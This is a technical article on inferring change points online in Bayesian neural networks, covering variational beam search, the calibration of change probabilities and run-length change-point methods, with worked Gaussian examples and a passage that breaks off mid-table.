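# Inferring change points online in neural networks under covariate shift, and the calibration of the inferred change probabilities

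## Learning from a stream whose distribution can change

Change point detection finds the times at which the distribution behind a sequence of observations changes. Offline methods analyze the whole sequence at once. Online methods evaluate each observation as it arrives, and they trade false alarms against missed changes and detection delay. A neural network that keeps learning after deployment faces the online problem. Because the network is itself the model of the data, deciding that the distribution has changed also determines how much of the earlier training to keep.

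In *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning*, Li, Boyd and colleagues (2020) inferred whether the data distribution had changed. They attached a yes-or-no variable to every batch of data and computed its probability while updating the network's weights. They found that with a large network and many observations, this probability usually ends up very close to 0 or 1. It is hard to tell from the probability alone whether the data justify such certainty, and the question draws on both Bayesian learning and the theory of forecast evaluation.

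### Batches, and two ways for them to differ

A data stream is an unending sequence of input-label pairs $(x, y)$, where the pair at time $t$ comes from an unknown distribution $p_t(x, y)$. Li and colleagues divide the stream into batches of one or more data points. They assume that all points in a batch come independently from one distribution, which may change from one batch to the next.

Any joint distribution factors as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and either factor can change. Under covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes but the relation of labels to inputs, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given only cartoons, where cats are still labeled as cats. Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes, so identical inputs may have different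 labels at different times, as *Drift Happens* (2026) defines it. For example, if a factory camera sorts photographs of tiles into "accept" and "reject", and the firm then tightens its standard for hairline cracks, the photographs look the same as before but some of their labels change.

The distinction matters for detection because finding a change in $p(y \mid x)$ typically requires labeled data, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes. It is also less clear than the definitions suggest, because a distribution determines $p(y \mid x)$ only where its inputs occur, as Chen and Xia point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026). If the photograph collection contained no cartoons, its label distribution for a cartoon is arbitrary, and we cannot use the photographs to confirm that the relation stayed the same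 for cartoons. Chen and Xia instead match old inputs with new ones by optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto the other with the least total movement, and compare labels within the matched pairs. This gives a well-defined number even when old and new inputs never overlap, but the number depends on how distance is measured. For their image tasks, Chen and Xia measured distance in the network's learned representation, and a different network would give different pairs.

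### The old posterior as the new prior

A Bayesian neural network stores a probability distribution over all settings of its weights, whereas an ordinary network stores one number for each weight. Settings that explain the data well get more probability. *Variational Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses an independent Gaussian for every weight, so the network stores a mean and a variance for each. The network predicts by averaging its outputs over this distribution.

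This lends itself to streams. Write $w$ for the weights and $D_t$ for batch $t$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(w \mid D_{1:t}) \;\propto\; p(w \mid D_{1:t-1})\; p(D_t \mid w).$$

The posterior after the last batch serves as the prior for the next one, so the learner can discard the old data. For a neural network, the product of prior and likelihood has no closed form, so Nguyen and colleagues replace it after every batch with the closest Gaussian of the permitted kind. They acknowledge that errors from repeated approximation may accumulate.

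A second difficulty remains even when the arithmetic is exact. The recursion takes for granted that every batch bears on the same weights. A straight line $y = ax + b$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ shows what follows. Here the posterior over slope and intercept stays exactly Gaussian, and its precision matrix $\Lambda$ (the inverse of the covariance matrix) changes with each point by

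$$\Lambda_{\text{new}} = \Lambda_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} x^2 & x \\ x & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The added term never reduces the precision in any direction and does not depend on the label $y$, so the posterior narrows by the same amount whether the new label lies near the old line or far from it.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the consequence with 40 points. The first 20 labels followed $y = 0.7x - 0.5$ and the other 20 followed $y = -0.7x + 0.5$. The inputs came evenly from the interval between −1 and 1 throughout, so this is a pure concept shift. The slope and intercept started with standard Gaussian priors, and the model assumed a noise variance of 0.1, so each point adds on average 10 to the precision of the intercept and 3.3 to that of the slope. The table shows what the update rule implies if every point contributes its average amount. Its last column gives how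 far the intercept moves when one further point, at $x = 0$, misses the fitted line by 1.

| Points seen | Intercept (mean ± s.d.) | Slope (mean ± s.d.) | Effect of one further point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 | 0.91 |
| 20 | −0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 0.047 |
| 40 | 0.00 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.09 | 0.024 |

After 40 points, the model's estimate is a flat line that generated none of the data, and its uncertainty about this line is lower than its uncertainty about the correct line was at point 20. The true intercept is now ten standard deviations from the estimate. It would take about 180 points from the second line to raise the estimate to 0.4. Li and colleagues call this catastrophic remembering, after catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks as it is trained on new ones.

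They describe the model's noise variance of 0.1 as the true noise scale, but the noise they generated has a standard deviation of 0.1 and hence a variance of 0.01. The model is therefore misspecified: no slope and intercept can make it match the process that generated the data, even before the line changes. With the correct variance, the posterior would be about three times narrower still, but the estimate would change at about the same rate.

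### The change variable and the evidence

The remedy of Li and colleagues is a change variable $s_t$ for each batch. If $s_t = 0$, the old posterior becomes the new prior as usual. If $s_t = 1$, the means stay where they are, but the method multiplies the precision by a broadening factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\Lambda_{\text{prior}} = \beta^{\,s_t}\,\Lambda_{\text{old}}.$$

The two-line regression used $\beta = 1/3.5$. At point 20 this widens the intercept's standard deviation from 0.07 to 0.13, and a single surprising point then moves the estimate by 0.15, about three times as far as before. When the regression could widen its uncertainty in this way and adopted the more probable value of $s_t$ after every point, it followed the data to the second line. This forgetting is only partial, whereas many older change point models start over after a change and track the run length, the number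 of steps since the last change.

To choose between the two values, the method compares how well each of them predicted the new batch. The measure is the evidence, the probability of the batch after averaging over the weights:

$$p(D_t \mid s_t, D_{1:t-1}) = \int p(D_t \mid w)\; p(w \mid s_t, D_{1:t-1})\; dw.$$

A broadened prior spreads its predictions over more outcomes, so its evidence is lower when the batch looks ordinary and higher when it is surprising. The change probability $m$ is the posterior probability that $s_t = 1$. Its log-odds, $\log\frac{m}{1-m}$, equal the prior log-odds $\xi_0$ plus the log evidence for a change minus the log evidence for no change. The log-odds are in nats if the logarithms are natural.

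Suppose that the 21st point is the first from the new line and lies exactly on it. Li and colleagues set the prior probability of a change to 0.35, so $\xi_0 = -0.62$. At $x = 0$, the new line is 1 above the old one, the evidence favors a change by 0.45 nats, and $m$ is 0.46. At $x = -1$, the gap between the lines is 2.4, the evidence favors a change by 6.8 nats, and $m$ is 0.998. At $x = 5/7$, where the lines cross, the point would count slightly against a change. The same change can therefore leave $m$ slightly below the prior of 0.35 or raise it almost to 1, depending on where the first input falls.

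For a neural network the integral is out of reach, and a computable substitute, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), takes its place. For any tractable distribution $q(w)$,

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D_t \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid s_t, D_{1:t-1})\big).$$

The first term measures fit to the current batch. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and it penalizes departure from the prior. In plain continual learning, the prior is the previous posterior, as *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2019) explains. The bound equals the log evidence minus the divergence between $q$ and the true posterior, so it never exceeds the log evidence. Li and colleagues maximize the bound twice, once for each value of $s_t$, and use the difference between the two results in place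 of the difference in log evidence. Their full method, variational beam search, does this for several histories of changes at once. If the approximation is worse for one value of $s_t$ than for the other, $m$ can be too high or too low, because the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference in log evidence.

### What it means for a change probability to be calibrated

A probability for a yes-or-no event is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, state the condition as $P(Y = 1 \mid X = x) = x$, where $X$ is the forecast and $Y$ the outcome. For example, among all batches with a change probability of $m = 0.9$, the distribution should have changed in 90%. Checking this requires a record of the changes that does not come from the model, so in practice experimenters usually introduce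 the shifts themselves.

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency of the event against the forecast. A calibrated forecast lies on the diagonal. The traditional method sorts forecasts into bins, and the diagram can vary a good deal with the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead fit the frequencies by isotonic regression, which requires only that they never fall as the forecast rises. The diagram is less informative for change probabilities because nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1, and at that scale 0.99 and 0.99999 look the same.

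Scoring rules pick up where the diagram gives out. For a forecast $m$ and an outcome $s$ of 0 or 1,

$$\text{Brier score} = (m - s)^2, \qquad \text{log score} = -s \log m - (1 - s)\log(1 - m).$$

Lower is better for both scores, and both are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected score only by stating the true probability. The log score penalizes extreme errors much more heavily. On a batch with no change, a change probability of $m = 0.999$ has a Brier score of 0.998 and a log score of 6.9 nats. If $m$ is a billionth below 1, the Brier score hardly changes, but the log score rises to 20.7 nats, and at $m = 1$ it is infinite. Among four solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compare, the one from the Korean Space Weather Agency has an infinite log score, although its reliability diagram looks good and its Brier score is better than that of another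 forecast. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom they quote, thought it unacceptable to treat one such miss as "an unforgivable sin". For a method that routinely produces probabilities within rounding error of 0 and 1, the choice of score can decide how it ranks against other methods.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In the image experiments of Li and colleagues, the distribution changes every third batch, so a detector that always outputs 1/3 is calibrated but does not distinguish batches with a change from those without. Its mean Brier score is 0.22, against 0 for a perfect detector. Dimitriadis and colleagues write the mean score as miscalibration minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate events from non-events) plus a term for the difficulty of the problem. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows that reducing miscalibration can make the overall score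 worse. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one recalibration method cut the miscalibration of image classifiers to a seventh of its original value, but more than doubled their Brier score and lowered accuracy from 95% to 89%.

Resin's case concerns class probabilities, such as 0.8 for "cat", as does most of the literature on calibration under shift, which has mixed findings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling, which rescales a network's outputs by a constant fitted on clean data. Under heavy cloud, one satellite-image model had a calibration error of 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), by contrast, found that current image models stay far better calibrated under shift than older ones, and that some are underconfident.

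None of this applies to $m$, because a class probability is a forecast about one image and a change probability is a forecast about a whole batch. A model can have either kind of calibration without the other. For example, a network whose $m$ is 1 for every batch loosens its weights each time, and it may relearn well enough for its class probabilities to match the frequencies even though only a third of the batches brought a change. Another network might flag each rotation of the images correctly but still assign 0.99 to wrong classes in the rotated images. The amounts of data also differ, since a batch that holds a third of CIFAR-10's training set supplies nearly 17,000 class forecasts and a single change forecast.

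Forecasters call a value near 0 or 1 sharp, which does not by itself make it overconfident. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, whereas calibration depends on both the forecast and the outcome. *Radar Maxima* (2025) notes that ideal rain forecasts would be 0 or 1 just as often as the observations are. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) states that the sharpest calibrated forecast also has the lowest expected loss. In the regression, the value of 0.998 at $x = -1$ is sharp, and the line had in fact changed.

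Detecting overconfidence requires counting errors over many batches. Suppose a method puts $m$ above 0.999 or below 0.001 on each of 100 batches, the number Li and colleagues used in their image experiments, and is right every time. At the 95% confidence level, this result is still compatible with an error rate of 3%. Ruling out an error rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 batches without a mistake.

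## The exact change probability in a small Gaussian model

Solving the log-odds formula for the change probability gives

$$m = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\frac{p(D_t \mid s_t=1, D_{1:t-1})}{p(D_t \mid s_t=0, D_{1:t-1})} + \xi_0\right), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

In a neural network, a lower bound replaces each evidence, so an extreme value of $m$ might come from the data, the model or the approximation. In a Gaussian model with one unknown mean, the evidence has a closed form, so the approximation can't be the cause.

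### One unknown mean

Suppose that data points scatter around an unknown mean with variance $\sigma^2$, and that a learner has estimated this mean from $N$ points. If it started with a flat prior, its posterior is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2/N$. If the learner assumes that a change has occurred, it widens this variance to $\sigma^2/(\beta N)$, as if it had forgotten all but $\beta N$ of its points.

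Now a batch of $n$ points arrives. Its average scatters around the true mean with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The scatter of the points around their own average is equally probable under both hypotheses and cancels, so only the gap $d$ between the batch average and the old estimate matters. Both hypotheses predict a Gaussian gap centered on zero, with variances

$$v_0 = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{n}\right), \qquad v_1 = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{\beta N} + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

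where $v_0$ assumes no change and $v_1$ assumes a change. The difference in log evidence is therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{d^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{v_0} - \frac{1}{v_1}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{v_1}{v_0}.$$

The term in $d^2$ favors the broadened prior more strongly as the gap grows. The logarithm is a penalty for that prior's wider spread, and it is the same for any gap.

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $N = n = 100$, $\beta = 2/3$, $\xi_0 = 0$ and a gap of 0.2, the gap's variance is 0.020 without a change and 0.025 with one. The reward is 0.200 nats and the penalty is 0.112, so the log-odds are 0.088 and the change probability $m$ is 0.52. This is sensible because, without a change, a gap of 0.2 would be only 1.4 standard deviations from zero.

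If the gap had been exactly zero, $m$ would have been 0.47, the lowest value possible for a batch of this size. The penalty for broadening limits the evidence against a change to at most $\tfrac12\log(1/\beta)$, here 0.20 nats, however large the batch. Evidence for a change has no upper limit because it grows with the square of the gap.

### The run-length recursion

Older Bayesian change point methods infer the run length instead. *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems* (Fearnhead and Liu, 2007) and *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gave exact online algorithms for this. Mellor and Shapiro (2013) note in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* that the two were developed independently.

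Adams and MacKay assume that the data fall into runs and that nature draws the parameters of every run afresh from the same prior. The prior probability of a change enters through the hazard. If $P_{\text{gap}}(g)$ is the prior probability that a run lasts $g$ steps, the hazard is the probability that it ends at step $\tau$, given that it has lasted that long:

$$H(\tau) = \frac{P_{\text{gap}}(\tau)}{\sum_{g \ge \tau} P_{\text{gap}}(g)}.$$

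When run lengths follow a geometric distribution with mean $\lambda$, the hazard is constant at $1/\lambda$. Adams and MacKay set it to 1/250 for well-drilling measurements and daily stock returns, and to 1/1000 for weekly counts of coal-mining disasters.

For each possible run length $r$, the algorithm stores a probability and a posterior based only on the data in that run. When a new point $x_t$ arrives, it takes four steps, given here for a constant hazard $H$:

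1. Predict: compute $\pi^{(r)}$, the probability density of $x_t$ given the data in the run of length $r$.
2. Grow: for each $r$, set $P(r_t = r+1, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r, x_{1:t-1})\,\pi^{(r)}\,(1-H)$.
3. Reset: set $P(r_t = 0, x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r, x_{1:t-1})\,\pi^{(r)}\,H$.
4. Normalize: divide all these values by their sum, which gives the probability of each run length.

The algorithm then updates the posterior of every surviving run with $x_t$ and assigns the original prior to run length 0. Since the list of run lengths grows by one at each step, Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least probable ones once their total probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001.

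Suppose the current run length is 100 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, and the hazard is 0.01. The new point has a density of 0.05 under the run of length 100, 0.20 under the run of length 5, and 0.30 under the fresh prior.

| | Long run continues | Short run continues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and MacKay | 0.685 | 0.305 | 0.010 |
| Fearnhead and Liu | 0.661 | 0.294 | 0.045 |

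In the top row, the probability of a change equals the hazard whatever the data, because the reset and growth steps both evaluate the density of the new point under the old runs, and these densities cancel. $P(r_t = 0)$ is therefore constant and cannot serve as an alarm. In this version, $r_t = 0$ means that a run has ended with $x_t$, so evidence that $x_t$ itself began a new run appears at run length 1.

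Fearnhead and Liu index their recursion by the time of the last change. If a change came just before the new point, they score that point under the fresh prior. With this convention, the point raises the probability of a change from 0.01 to 0.045. The convention matches $m$, which also concerns whether the newest data followed a change.

Identifying change points from a distribution over run lengths takes some judgment. Li and colleagues, who used the method of Adams and MacKay as a baseline, found that the most probable run length was often already greater than one when a change occurred. They had to set a threshold by hand and used 50 for their recordings of basketball players' movements.

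### Full and partial resets

A learner that keeps only its single most probable run length either continues the run or resets it. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability for this case, which is the formula for $m$ with $\xi_0 = \log\frac{H}{1-H}$. A hazard of 1/250 therefore gives prior log-odds of −5.5. Psychologists use the same shortcut to model human learning. The review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a "reduced Bayesian model" that considers only whether a change occurred on the most recent trial.

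The remaining difference between the two methods is the prior they use after a change. Adams and MacKay's method resets to the original prior, while Li and colleagues' method uses the broadened posterior. The table shows the log-odds for both in the one-mean example. The full reset uses a fresh prior with variance 1, centered on the old estimate for simplicity.

| Points in old estimate and in batch | Gap | Partial reset ($\beta = 2/3$) | Full reset |
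|---|---|---|---|
| 100 each | 0 | −0.11 | −1.96 |
| 100 each | 0.2 | 0.09 | −0.98 |
| 100 each | 1 | 4.89 | 22.5 |
| 10,000 each | 0 | −0.11 | −4.26 |
| 10,000 each | 0.2 | 19.9 | 95.7 |

With 100 points on each side, a gap of 0.2 is slight evidence for a partial reset but clear evidence against a full one. The full reset's fresh prior, with variance 1, makes much larger gaps likely and gives little probability to one this small. Evidence against a full reset also grows with the amount of data, whereas evidence against a partial reset stays at 0.11 nats.

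The resets also differ in how far the learner moves its estimate. Without a change, it moves halfway to the new batch average, by 0.10. It moves by 0.12 with a partial reset and by 0.198 with a full reset. A mild partial reset is thus a small correction, and the learner may need several in a row to reach a new regime. Li and colleagues saw this in the basketball data, where values of $\beta$ closer to 1 produced more detected change points. This makes calibration harder to check, because $s_t = 1$ may be correct on several successive batches after one real change.

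Under a partial reset, the size of the assumed change also depends on how much data the learner has already seen. Widening the posterior has the same effect on the prediction as adding a random shift of variance $\sigma^2(1/\beta - 1)/N$. The shift has a standard deviation of 0.07 if the old estimate rests on 100 points, but only 0.007 if it rests on 10,000. Li and colleagues considered adding a fixed variance to every parameter instead, but rejected this because it removes the most information from the most precisely estimated parameters. They also found that it performed worse. Multiplying the precision by $\beta$ removes the same 0.20 nats in every direction.

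If each change fully resets the parameters, everything before the last change is irrelevant, and at time $t$ the learner needs only about $t$ hypotheses. *Switch-Reset Models* (Bracegirdle and Barber, 2011) shows that the computation for exact filtering in this class of models grows as $T^2$ over a series of length $T$. After a partial reset, the posterior still depends on every earlier decision, so the number of histories doubles with each batch. This is why Li and colleagues track only a few of them by beam search.

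The argument for keeping some old information is that changes are rarely total. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Change-Point Detection in Linear Regression with Autoregressive Errors* that a full restart discards good regression coefficients when only the noise variance has changed. Their method has separate change variables for the coefficients and the noise variance, each triggering a partial reset, so each batch has four possible explanations.

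### How the log-odds grow

If the model has several parameters, each with its own data and an independent posterior, the evidences multiply, so the log-evidence differences add. If ten parameters each show the gap of 0.2 from the example, the log-odds are 0.88 and $m$ is 0.71. With 100 such parameters, the log-odds are 8.8 and $m$ is 0.9999, even though no single gap would be convincing.

More data have a similar effect. For a single parameter with $N = n = 10{,}000$, the variances fall to 0.00020 and 0.00025. The same gap of 0.2 now gives log-odds of 19.9, which leaves a probability of about two in a billion that nothing changed. For $N = n$ and $\beta = 2/3$, the log-odds are

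$$0.05\,\frac{n d^2}{\sigma^2} - 0.112 + \xi_0,$$

so for a fixed gap they rise in proportion to the batch size.

This requires both the old estimate and the new batch to be precise. If the old estimate is based on 100 points, even an infinitely large batch raises the log-odds only to 0.46, because the old estimate is accurate only to about 0.1. If the old estimate is based on 10,000 points but the batch has only 100, the log-odds are 0.007.

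This certainty is justified if the model's assumptions are true, because an exact posterior probability is calibrated when the data follow its model. In a long stream where changes occur at the assumed rate and both the shifts and the noise follow the assumed distributions, with $\xi_0 = 0$, log-odds of 8.8 are about 6,900 times as frequent among batches with a change as among batches without one. The distribution has changed in 99.99% of the batches that receive $m = 0.9999$.

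The condition is demanding, however, and the gap of 0.2 with 10,000 points does not meet it. This gap is 14 standard deviations from zero without a change and 12.6 with one, because the model makes all but very small shifts improbable once the old estimate is this precise. The value of $m$ correctly compares the two hypotheses, but it does not show that both fit the data badly.

Data that do follow the model carry much less evidence per parameter. With $N = n$ and $\beta = 2/3$, a parameter contributes on average 0.013 nats when there is a change and −0.012 when there is none. For 100 parameters, the log-odds after a change are typically about 1.3, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the change remains far from certain. For 100,000 parameters, they average about 1,340 after a change and −1,160 otherwise, with a standard deviation of around 50 either way. A model with this many separately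 observed parameters would correctly give $m$ within rounding error of 0 or 1 on practically every batch. The networks of Li and colleagues have up to hundreds of thousands of weights, so extreme values of $m$ don't prove a fault. Whether such values are justified depends on how many independent pieces of evidence the weights supply.

Adding up evidence across parameters can also hide a change. If one of 1,000 parameters shifts enough that its gap is 1 and the other 999 stay the same, the shifted parameter contributes 4.9 nats in favor of a change, but the others together contribute −11.6 on average, and $m$ falls to about 0.001. This happens because a single change variable covers all the parameters, so $m$ measures the probability that they moved as a group. With separate change variables, like the two that Jeong and colleagues use, the model could judge the shifted parameter on its own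 data.

### One parameter counted a hundred times

Now suppose the 100 parameters are copies of one. For instance, a data set might have 100 columns that repeat the same thermometer reading, with the model estimating a mean for each column. If the thermometer's average moves by 0.2, all 100 gaps are 0.2. There is only one piece of evidence, so the correct log-odds are 0.088 and $m$ should be 0.52. A model that assumes independence counts this evidence 100 times, so it gets log-odds of 8.8 and puts $m$ at 0.9999.

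The effect on calibration is severe. Suppose changes occur in half of all batches and the thermometer otherwise behaves as the one-mean model assumes. In the model with 100 copies, $m$ is then above 0.999 for 18% of the batches without a change and 23% of the batches with one, so only 56% of the batches with $m$ above 0.999 contain a change. The calculation is exact, and the error comes entirely from the assumption of independence.

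Li and colleagues make a related assumption when they approximate the posterior of a network by a separate Gaussian for each weight. Real weights lie somewhere between independent and perfectly copied, and assuming independence can do more than overcount the evidence. Suppose the errors of the 100 estimates had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, and every gap was again exactly 0.2. The correct log-odds would then be −10.8, because none of the 99 independent differences between the parameters would have changed. The model that assumes independence would still give 8.8, which puts almost all the probability on the wrong answer.

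### A wrong prior and wrong evidence

The formula for $m$ has two inputs, and errors in them have different effects. Suppose changes occur in a third of all batches, but the learner uses $\xi_0 = 0$, which assumes they occur in half. Its log-odds are then too high by $\log 2 = 0.69$ on every batch, whatever the batch size and the number of parameters. This matters when the evidence is weak. In the one-mean example, the learner computes $m = 0.52$ when the correct value is 0.35. With 100 independent parameters, it computes 0.9999 when the correct value is 0.9997, a difference that would rarely affect a decision.

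A wrong prior is also fairly easy to correct. One can count the changes in a stretch of data where they are known and adjust $\xi_0$. Duran-Martin and colleagues describe a variant of the run-length method that tracks the number of changes so far and uses it to learn how often changes occur.

An error in the evidence, such as counting copies as independent or using the wrong noise variance, changes with the data, so adding a constant to the log-odds cannot correct it. Lowering the log-odds for the copied parameters from 8.8 to the correct 0.088 would take a prior probability of change of about 1 in 6,300. With that prior, if the next batch had a gap of 0.3, the learner's log-odds would be 25 instead of the correct 0.34. Dividing the log-evidence difference by 100 would give the right answer for every gap here, but only because there are exactly 100 perfect copies. If the parameters were independent,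 the same division would reduce a correct change probability of 0.9999 to 0.52.

In practice, researchers often tune the prior to improve predictions. Li and colleagues tuned the hazard of their run-length baseline to 0.3 for malware data, 0.6 for gas sensors, 0.9 for electricity prices and 0.99 for basketball. Taken literally, the last value means that the players' movements start a new regime at almost every step. More plausibly, a high hazard helped the baseline by making it forget quickly. A prior chosen this way may improve predictions, but there is no reason to expect the resulting change probabilities to match the frequency of real changes, even when the evidence is exact.

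## Variational beam search: tracking several histories of change

The number of possible histories doubles with each batch, so Li and colleagues' variational beam search keeps at most $K$ of them. Each history is a sequence of zeros and ones, $s_1, \dots, s_t$, with its own Gaussian over the network's weights and its own probability, which we call the history's share to distinguish it from those weights.

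### Two priors and two fits for every history

Write $q_{t-1}(w)$ for a history's posterior after the last batch. The method derives two priors for the new batch from it:

$$p(w \mid s_t) = \begin{cases} q_{t-1}(w) & \text{if } s_t = 0,\\[4pt] \dfrac{q_{t-1}(w)^{\beta}}{\int q_{t-1}(w')^{\beta}\,dw'} & \text{if } s_t = 1. \end{cases}$$

Raising a Gaussian posterior to the power $\beta$ and renormalizing it multiplies its precision matrix by $\beta$. A Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ has entropy $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so dividing the variance by $\beta$ adds $\tfrac12\log(1/\beta)$ nats of entropy, regardless of $\sigma$.

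Adding the same noise to every weight removes more information from the weights that are known more precisely. If one weight has a standard deviation of 0.01 and another has a standard deviation of 1, adding noise with a variance of 0.01 to both removes 2.31 nats of information from the first and 0.005 from the second. Using $\beta = 2/3$ instead removes 0.20 nats from each.

A drawback of this choice, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that it does not correspond to any fixed rule for how the weights move from one batch to the next. As in the one-mean model, the assumed change shrinks as the learner receives more data.

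The method then fits a Gaussian to the new batch under each prior by maximizing the ELBO. Call the two maximized bounds $L_1$ (change) and $L_0$ (no change), and write $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the prior probabilities of the two values of $s_t$. With the fits held fixed, the bound for the weights and the change variable together depends only on $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = m\,(\log p_1 - \log m + L_1) + (1-m)\,(\log p_0 - \log(1-m) + L_0).$$

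This function is concave, so it has a single maximum, where its derivative is zero:

$$\log\frac{m}{1-m} = L_1 - L_0 + \xi_0.$$

It is the exact formula for the change probability, with bounds in place of log evidences. For large networks, Li and colleagues also divide both bounds by an evidence temperature. Substituting this $m$ back gives the maximum, $\log(p_1 e^{L_1} + p_0 e^{L_0})$, which approximates the log probability of the new batch given the history when it is not known whether a change occurred. This value will matter when we compare histories.

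### From greedy search to a beam

With $K = 1$, the method becomes variational greedy search. It computes $m$, keeps the fit under $s_t = 1$ if $m$ exceeds one half and the fit under $s_t = 0$ otherwise, and never revisits the decision. A "shy" variant makes the same decisions but outputs an estimate only when a change ends a stretch of stable data, which makes the results easier to read.

For larger $K$, the algorithm runs as follows.

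1. Fit the first batch in the ordinary way and set $s_1 = 0$.
2. For each new batch, extend every history by $s_t = 0$ and by $s_t = 1$, fit both versions, and compute $m$ for that history.
3. Multiply the history's share by $m$ for the version with a change and by $1 - m$ for the version without.
4. Discard histories until $K$ remain, and rescale their shares so that they add up to 1.

Keeping the $K$ histories with the largest shares worked poorly because the survivors tended to differ only in their latest entries. An earlier version of the paper, *Variational Beam Search for Online Learning with Distribution Shifts* (Li, Boyd and colleagues, 2020), describes a rule that keeps the beam diverse. The two continuations of one history form a family. The algorithm drops the lowest-ranked third of the $2K$ candidates, then keeps the best $K$ of the rest, including at least one member of every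 remaining family.

Suppose that $K = 3$ and the candidates have these shares:

| History | First continuation | Second continuation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The search first drops the candidates with 0.01 and 0.02. An ordinary beam would then keep 0.50, 0.25 and 0.12. The diversity rule instead keeps 0.50, 0.12 and 0.10, so it discards a continuation of A with a share of 0.25 and keeps a continuation of C with 0.10. This is reasonable for a search, since C may do better later. It is less reasonable if the weights are read as probabilities, because the survivors held only 72% of the total and rescaling gives them the other 28%.

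Time and memory grow in proportion to $K$, because each batch requires $2K$ fits. In a linear regression on malware data, plain continual learning finished within ten minutes on a laptop, greedy search took two and a half hours, and beams of three and six took about six and twelve hours. Li and colleagues attribute most of the gap between plain learning and their method to inverting the precision matrix, and note that a standard formula for updating an inverse would reduce this computation from cubic to quadratic in the number of features. With neural networks the fits can run in parallel. On images, a beam of three running on six graphics processors took five hours, the same time as plain continual learning.

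### Thirty points around a step function

The simplest demonstration has 30 equally spaced points scattered around a level that jumps twice, by 1 each time, at randomly chosen positions. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the size of a jump. Li and colleagues set the prior probability of a change at 0.1 per point, not far from the true rate of 2 in 30. They modeled a change as added noise with a variance of 1, the kind of broadening they reject elsewhere, instead of multiplying the precision by $\beta$. The evidence can be computed exactly in this model.

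Greedy search missed the double jump. Beam search with a beam of two also kept a history that included both jumps. This history was less probable at first, but it became the more probable of the two at step 23 in the published version of the experiment and around step 20 in the earlier version.

We can see why waiting helps in a simplified example. Suppose that a learner starts from a flat prior, that ten points put the old level at 0, and that every later point lands exactly on the new level of 1. The middle column below gives $m$ for a greedy learner that has so far kept $s_t = 0$. The last column compares the history in which the level changed at the first new point with the history in which nothing changed, and gives the exact share of the former.

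| Points at the new level | Greedy change probability | Share of the history with a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

One point at the new level raises the log-odds of a change by 0.66 nats, too little to overcome prior log-odds of −2.2. The greedy learner therefore absorbs the point into its old estimate, which moves toward the new level, so later points give it weaker evidence of a change than the first did. Beam search loses no evidence by delaying the decision, because it keeps both histories, and the one with a change gains probability by predicting the second and third points much better than the one without.

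### What the published shares leave out

That credit comes from a factor that the published formula does not contain. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a history after batch $t$ is

$$P(s_{1:t} \mid D_{1:t}) \;\propto\; \underbrace{P(s_{1:t-1} \mid D_{1:t-1})}_{\text{old share}}\;\; \underbrace{p(D_t \mid s_{1:t-1}, D_{1:t-1})}_{\text{prediction of the batch}}\;\; \underbrace{P(s_t \mid s_{1:t-1}, D_{1:t})}_{m \text{ or } 1-m}.$$

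In the paper, the second line of the recursion for these probabilities has only the first and third factors, and so does the pseudocode of Li and colleagues, as in step 3 above. The middle factor matters because histories with different pasts have different posteriors and so predict the batch differently. Rescaling would remove it only if it were the same for all histories. The general recursion of Duran-Martin and colleagues keeps the corresponding factor, and it covers this case if the auxiliary variable is the whole history.

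Suppose history A has a share of 0.6, history B has a share of 0.4, and the prior probability of a change is 0.5. The batch is ten times as probable under B as under A.

| Continuation | Probability density of the batch | Share by the published product | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no change | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| A, change | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
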